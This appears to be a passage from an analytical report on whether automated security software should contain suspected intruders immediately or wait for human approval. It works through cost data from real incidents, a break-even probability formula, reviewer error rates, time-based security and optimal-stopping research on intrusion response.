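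Much of the harm fell on other companies. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that estimates the cost of UK cyber attacks, put the total loss at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Nearly all of it was lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off workers. The centre also considered effects on job security and health, but noted that the incident hadn't endangered lives the way an attack on a hospital might, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*.

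Nobody outside JLR can tell how much of this loss the shutdown caused. If the attackers were about to damage the systems that run the factories, production might have stopped for longer without the shutdown. The centre thought JLR's decision suggested at least a significant risk of this, according to Upstox's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack caused £1.9 billion hit* (2025). But the centre inferred the danger from JLR's reaction to it, and JLR hasn't published enough detail for anyone to check.

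A false alarm that led to the same shutdown would cost about as much per day as a real attack. The shutdown would probably end sooner, because no compromised machines would need rebuilding. But the company would first have to make sure there was no intruder, which could take days for a global network. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* reports that a mistake by Microsoft's automatic attack disruption could be as disruptive as an attack, and that Microsoft was therefore introducing the feature cautiously.

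### What companies don't report

These companies' reports don't establish a typical cost for wrongful containment. Cloudflare published a minute-by-minute timeline and failure rates for each product, but no estimate of its customers' losses. Microsoft's statement on the Entra lockouts included neither the number of accounts affected nor a cost. The security company SOCRadar reported that Microsoft would send its review of the incident to the affected customers. Co-op and JLR published their costs, probably because losses that large have to appear in their results, but those costs came from real attacks.

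Wrongful containments that become public do much more damage than the average one, because a mistake that takes down a service used by thousands of companies needs an explanation, while a wrongly isolated laptop doesn't. Treating the public cases as typical would therefore make automatic containment look worse than it is. An average over all cases would make it look better than it is, because thousands of minor mistakes could hide a single one that stopped a factory.

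Published accuracy figures don't show what wrongful containment costs. As trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* points out, Microsoft's 99% is a standard for its detectors, not a rate of wrongful isolations. The simulated company had two wrongful isolations a day, but that rate wasn't measured on a real network and doesn't include the financial cost.

Security vendors could collect much better data with little extra work. Microsoft lets customers undo any automatic containment action, and it could ask them why when they do. Two answers, "the device is clean now" and "the device was never compromised", would be enough to separate successful containment from mistakes. Combined with each device's time offline and role on the network, the answers would give a rate of wrongful containment and a rough cost for laptops and for servers.

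## Weighing delay against wrongful containment

Whether software should wait for approval depends on which of two losses is larger on average. Waiting gives a real intruder more time to spread, while acting at once on a false alert removes a reviewer's chance to prevent a wrongful containment. With rough estimates of both losses, an organisation can work out how likely an attack has to be before acting at once is the better choice.

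### The break-even point

The calculation uses seven quantities. Their example values are invented, except for the 29 minutes, which is CrowdStrike's average breakout time and a poor guide to the typical attack.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the alert is real | Varies |
| *L* | Loss if the intruder spreads | $1 million |
| *C* | Cost of wrongful containment | $500 to $2 million |
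| *r* | Share of mistakes a reviewer stops | 0.9 |
| *a* | Minutes from entry to automatic containment | 5 |
| *d* | Minutes that approval adds | 10 |
| *q*(*t*) | Chance that the intruder has spread by minute *t* | 1 − exp(−*t*/29) |

The average loss per alert under each policy is:

- Acting at once: *p*·*L*·*q*(*a*) + (1 − *p*)·*C*
- Asking first: *p*·*L*·*q*(*a* + *d*) + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *r*)·*C*

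The factor 1 − *r* is there because reviewers let some mistakes through, and those cost the same either way. Subtracting one line from the other shows that acting at once is better when

*p*·*L*·[*q*(*a* + *d*) − *q*(*a*)] > (1 − *p*)·*r*·*C*

The left side is the extra loss from waiting, and the right side is the cost of the wrongful containments a reviewer would have stopped. For now, this comparison assumes that reviewers never reject a real attack. It also assumes that containing the intruder before they spread prevents the whole loss, and that containing them afterwards prevents none of it.

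In the example, an intruder who hasn't spread yet is equally likely to do so in any coming minute. About 16% have spread after five minutes and 40% after fifteen, so waiting for approval adds 0.245 to the chance of spread. That costs about $245,000 per real attack. The break-even value of *p* then depends on what a mistake costs:

| Cost of wrongful containment | Acting at once pays if *p* is above |
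|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% |
| $200,000 | 42% |
| $2 million | 88% |

If wrongly isolating a laptop costs about $500, software should isolate laptops immediately even if only one alert in 500 is real. For a system that costs $2 million to isolate by mistake, nearly nine in ten alerts would have to be real to justify immediate isolation.

Microsoft's stated precision of 99% would exceed all three thresholds, but *p* has to be the precision for the kind of machine in question. A detector could be right 99% of the time overall because nearly all its detections are on laptops, and still be wrong about half the payment servers it flags. *C* also has to include everything one mistake cuts off, so if a faulty rule would isolate a hundred servers together, *C* is the harm from losing all hundred.

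*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports simulated median times to contain of 8.9 minutes for software and 28.7 minutes for human review. Using these times in place of 5 and 15 minutes raises the added chance of spread to 0.364 and lowers the $200,000 threshold to 33%. Fourteen of the software's 16 daily isolations were correct, so *p* was about 88%, well above the threshold for acting at once. But if the simulated company had only one detectable attack a month and still made two wrongful isolations a day, only about one isolation in 61 would be correct. Acting at once would then be worthwhile only for machines that cost less than about $6,700 to isolate by mistake. These estimates are rough because they treat every attack as taking the median time and leave out the attacks that the model dismissed.

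How breakout times vary matters as much as their average. If nine in ten intruders spread after ten minutes and the rest after 200 minutes, the average is still 29 minutes, but the $200,000 threshold falls to 17%. If every intruder takes at least 25 minutes, acting at once has no benefit.

### Reviewers who reject real attacks

Let *s* be the share of real attacks that a reviewer mistakes for false alarms. Those intruders stay connected, and if nobody catches them later they will eventually spread. The left side of the comparison becomes

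*p*·*L*·[*q*(*a* + *d*) − *q*(*a*) + *s*·(1 − *q*(*a* + *d*))]

The analysts in Bono's phishing trial rejected 12% of the correct malicious verdicts and 46% of the false ones. If approvers rejected isolations at the same rates, the $200,000 threshold would fall from 42% to 22%, because they would miss real attacks and stop fewer mistaken isolations.

The new term is separate from the cost of delay. Even if approval took no time, reviewers who rejected 12% of real attacks would cost about $100,000 per attack in this example. An organisation with poor reviewers may therefore have a good reason to drop approval, regardless of how fast its attackers are.

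The quality of review also depends on how often the software requests approval. Ghanem argues that approving each action at high volume catches fewer mistakes than auditing a sample of actions within well-set limits. In the programming test that Hyrax relayed, reviewers who had answered fifty or more requests caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. With *r* at 0.05 and no rejected attacks, the $200,000 threshold is 4%. A SOC that requires approval for every action could end up with reviewers who catch too few mistakes to justify the delay.

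*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a similar break-even formula for payments, comparing automatic decisions with human review of every transaction. The formula counts fraud that automation blocks and reviewers would have missed as a gain, and counts fraud that automation approves and reviewers would have caught as a loss. It also counts every legitimate payment that automation blocks as a loss, which in effect assumes that reviewers never block one. It has no term for delay.

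It includes the cost of the review, which the containment formula above leaves out. If waking an analyst costs $500, there is no point asking about a laptop that costs $500 to isolate by mistake, because even if every alert were false, the reviews would cost as much as the mistakes they prevented.

### When the intruder has already spread

Faster attackers don't always strengthen the case for skipping approval. The table shows what a ten-minute wait adds to the chance of spread in four situations:

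| Average breakout | Automatic containment at | Added chance of spread | Threshold for a $200,000 mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.245 | 42% |
| 29 minutes | 120 minutes | 0.005 | 97% |
| 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.385 | 32% |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 0.007 | 96% |

If the software needs two hours to notice the intruder, nearly all intruders have spread by then, and another ten minutes changes almost nothing. The same happens when the average breakout is one minute and the software needs five. For these delays, the gain from skipping approval is largest at an average breakout of about nine minutes. (In general, with this form of *q*, the peak is at *d* divided by the natural logarithm of (*a* + *d*)/*a*.)

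The case for containing an intruder without waiting for approval gets stronger as the average breakout time falls from 29 minutes to nine, then weaker below nine minutes unless detection also speeds up. If the software could contain an intruder ten seconds after entry, skipping approval would stop about 85% of attackers who average one minute to break out from spreading, and the threshold would drop to 18%.

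One of Ghanem's conditions for giving software more autonomy is that the time available for a decision is shorter than a competent review takes. A one-minute breakout meets this condition, but if detection takes five minutes, the software is also too late to stop it. The condition should compare the review time with the time left after detection.

Containment may still prevent damage after the intruder first spreads. Suppose the intruder also copies files worth $5,000 a minute until contained. A ten-minute wait then costs another $50,000 no matter how early the intruder spread, and the threshold for the one-minute attacker falls from 96% to 76%. This holds only if the containment covers the machines the intruder is using by then.

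### Time-based security

The idea of comparing attackers' and defenders' times is older than the concept of breakout time. *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) presented it as a set of formulas for practitioners. Schwartau (2000) recalled in Times Higher Education that he had worked on the problem with a colleague on bar napkins in Warsaw.

Schwartau's rule is *P* > *D* + *R*. A system is secure if its protection lasts longer (*P*) than defenders need to detect an attack (*D*) and react to it (*R*). Bank vaults have ratings for how long they resist a cutting torch. Nobody could give such a figure for a network, so Schwartau advised setting *P* to zero and measuring exposure, *E* = *D* + *R*, which is the time an intruder has to do damage.

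In his worked example, the software detects an attack in ten seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, that person takes five minutes to reach a place where they can act, and the fix takes two more. The exposure is 9 minutes 10 seconds, and he would ask audiences how much damage an intruder could do in that time. He chose five minutes for the journey "so as not to embarrass them", and noted that notification alone could take 64 hours, from 5:00 p.m. on Friday to 9:00 a.m. on Monday. Automatic containment would remove the notification and the journey, which take seven of the nine minutes, while approval by phone would remove only the journey.

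Exposure is a useful measure of the harm a delay causes when damage builds up steadily. But the rule has two gaps as a test of whether to wait for approval. First, it compares single times, so it counts a network as secure when breakout takes 29 minutes and a person acts at minute 15, even though 40% of intruders in the example above have already spread by then. Second, it has no term for reacting to a false alarm, so under the rule a faster reaction is always better. Vendors who argue only from breakout times also leave out false alarms.

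Schwartau wanted management to agree in advance which reaction an administrator should take under each condition, so that the administrator could act first and call the managers afterwards. This is pre-authorisation, except that the approval goes to a person instead of a program.

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turns the rule into a game between an attacker and a defender. It opens with a 2014 hijacking by a co-pilot who announced what he was doing, so the defenders knew well before the plane landed. But the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort, because the Swiss Air Force didn't fly before 8:00.

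They also searched a public database of security incidents for real values of the three times. Among 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malware, they found exact discovery times for 150, specific containment times for 59 and exact times to data theft for five, and they judged this data insufficient. Security companies have published much more timing data since, but mostly as averages and medians, and the break-even formula needs the whole distribution.

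### Isolating first and reviewing afterwards

Intruders can usually reach more of a network as they compromise more machines, so the damage may grow faster the longer they stay. Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues (2026) model ransomware as a disease outbreak in *Bending the Curve*. They suggest that a SOC divide the number of newly compromised machines in each interval by the number in the previous one, and isolate more widely if the ratio stays above 1 for two intervals. In their example, new compromises rise from 8 in one hour to 12 in the next, a ratio of 1.5. If the outbreak kept growing at that rate, a ten-minute wait would make it about 7% larger.

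That last figure isn't theirs. They discuss isolation delay only in words, and leave detection and reporting delays for later models. Their intervals last 30 to 120 minutes, so watching two of them takes one to four hours, and a ten-minute approval adds little to that. But they advise isolating a segment early, and reversing the decision if necessary, instead of waiting for encryption to begin in several places. They add that in a hospital, early isolation may shift the risk from the network to the patients.

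Provisional containment applies the same idea to single machines. Suppose the $200,000 cost of a mistake builds up evenly over four hours, and a reviewer can undo the isolation after ten minutes. A mistake the reviewer catches would cost $8,333 instead of $200,000. The reviewer catches nine in ten, so acting at once costs an extra $7,500 per false alert compared with asking first. The gain on each real attack is still $245,000, so the threshold falls from 42% to about 3%.

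The fall from 42% to 3% depends on some generous assumptions. Changing them one at a time gives:

| Change | Acting at once pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Undoing the isolation takes another 30 minutes | 11% |
| $50,000 of the cost comes immediately | 17% |
| Reviewers undo only half the mistakes | 26% |
| The whole cost comes immediately | 42% |

The third row could describe a production line that stops with half-finished parts on it. If all the loss occurs immediately, for example because isolation ruins a batch of chemicals, reviewing the containment decision afterwards can't reduce it. The second row is also realistic, since Cloudflare's engineers needed about half an hour to undo their mistake after finding it.

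The fourth row compares reviewers who stop 90% of mistakes when asked beforehand with reviewers who undo only 50% afterwards. Reviewers might become less careful afterwards because the machine is already offline, and leaving it there feels safer than letting a possible intruder back in. They might also do better, because they can take longer over the evidence without giving the intruder more time. An organisation that switches to provisional containment should measure the share of mistakes its reviewers undo, because a drop from 90% to 50% does far more harm than taking an extra half hour to undo each mistake.

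Reviewers' mistaken rejections of real attacks affect the threshold much less. If reviewers wrongly release 12% of intruders after ten minutes, the threshold rises only from 3.0% to 3.4%, because the same reviewers would have refused to contain those intruders if asked for approval first.

### What optimal-stopping research proves

So far, *p* has been fixed at the moment of the alert. In practice it changes as evidence arrives, so even software that needs no approval may do better to wait. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of choosing when to act if waiting brings information but also has drawbacks.

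*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) applies optimal stopping to a defender with one available action, blocking all outside access to the network. This stops any intrusion but also cuts off service to legitimate users. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, extend the problem to several actions taken in a fixed order, ending with the complete block.

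Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, gives the fullest account of this trade-off. In the model, the defender sees alerts and login attempts but not the intruder. Every 30 seconds, the defender uses the latest counts to update the probability that an intrusion is under way, then either acts or waits. Hammar proves that when the defender has only one action to take, the optimal policy is to wait until the probability reaches a certain threshold and then act.

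When there are several actions, each has its own threshold, which is at least as high as the one before. In Hammar's tests, the first action revokes users' certificates, the second blocks suspicious addresses and the third blocks everyone. Blocking everyone therefore requires at least as much certainty as the milder actions. This part of the proof also requires that higher counts be stronger evidence of an intrusion.

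The proof supports the general form of the break-even formula, in which software acts only above a threshold probability. But the threshold depends on rewards and penalties that Hammar has to assume. In one of his examples, each 30 seconds of service earns a reward of 1, each 30 seconds of intrusion carries a penalty of 1.1, and stopping the intrusion earns 1. A company that considered an intrusion ten times as bad as an outage would want to act on much weaker evidence.

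Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, show that optimal strategies still have thresholds when the attacker adapts to the defender. Their costs are also assumptions. A needless action costs a fixed amount divided by the number of actions the defender has left. With three actions, wrongly blocking everyone costs three times as much as wrongly taking the mildest step. Real differences can be far larger, such as the difference between locking one account and closing a whole zone of Co-op's network.

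The alert counts, by contrast, come from measurements. Hammar ran scripted attacks on a virtual copy of a company network and collected 21,000 samples. Alert counts during intrusions mostly overlapped with those during normal operation, so a single 30-second reading is weak evidence and the defender has to combine several. The three scripted attackers took one action every 30 seconds, and each could finish within ten minutes. An approval that took ten minutes would have come too late to interrupt any of them, but Hammar chose their pace, so this isn't evidence about real intruders.

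None of these models includes a reviewer, but Hammar and Stadler suggest that a threshold could determine when to alert a person as well as when to act automatically. Calling an analyst is much less disruptive than isolating a server, so it should have a much lower threshold. A SOC could page someone when an attack is merely possible and let the software isolate the server if the probability climbs. The analyst would then already be looking at the evidence, and approval might take two minutes instead of ten.

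The best detection threshold may also change during the day. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, studied a water network, where an attack does more damage when demand is high. In their model, the defender's loss is the cost of investigating false alarms plus the damage done before detection, and the attacker knows the thresholds and picks the worst moment for the defender. Making the detector more sensitive at critical times and less sensitive at others led to smaller losses than one fixed setting, even after counting a cost for each change.

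The cost of wrongful containment and the length of the approval delay both vary with the time of day. Suppose isolating a payment server by mistake costs $200,000 at noon and $20,000 at 3:00 a.m., and approval takes three minutes at noon and an hour at night. With the other example values unchanged, isolating the server immediately has the lower expected cost when the probability of a real attack is above 69% at noon or above about 2% at night. The company could require approval to isolate that server during the day and let software isolate it overnight.
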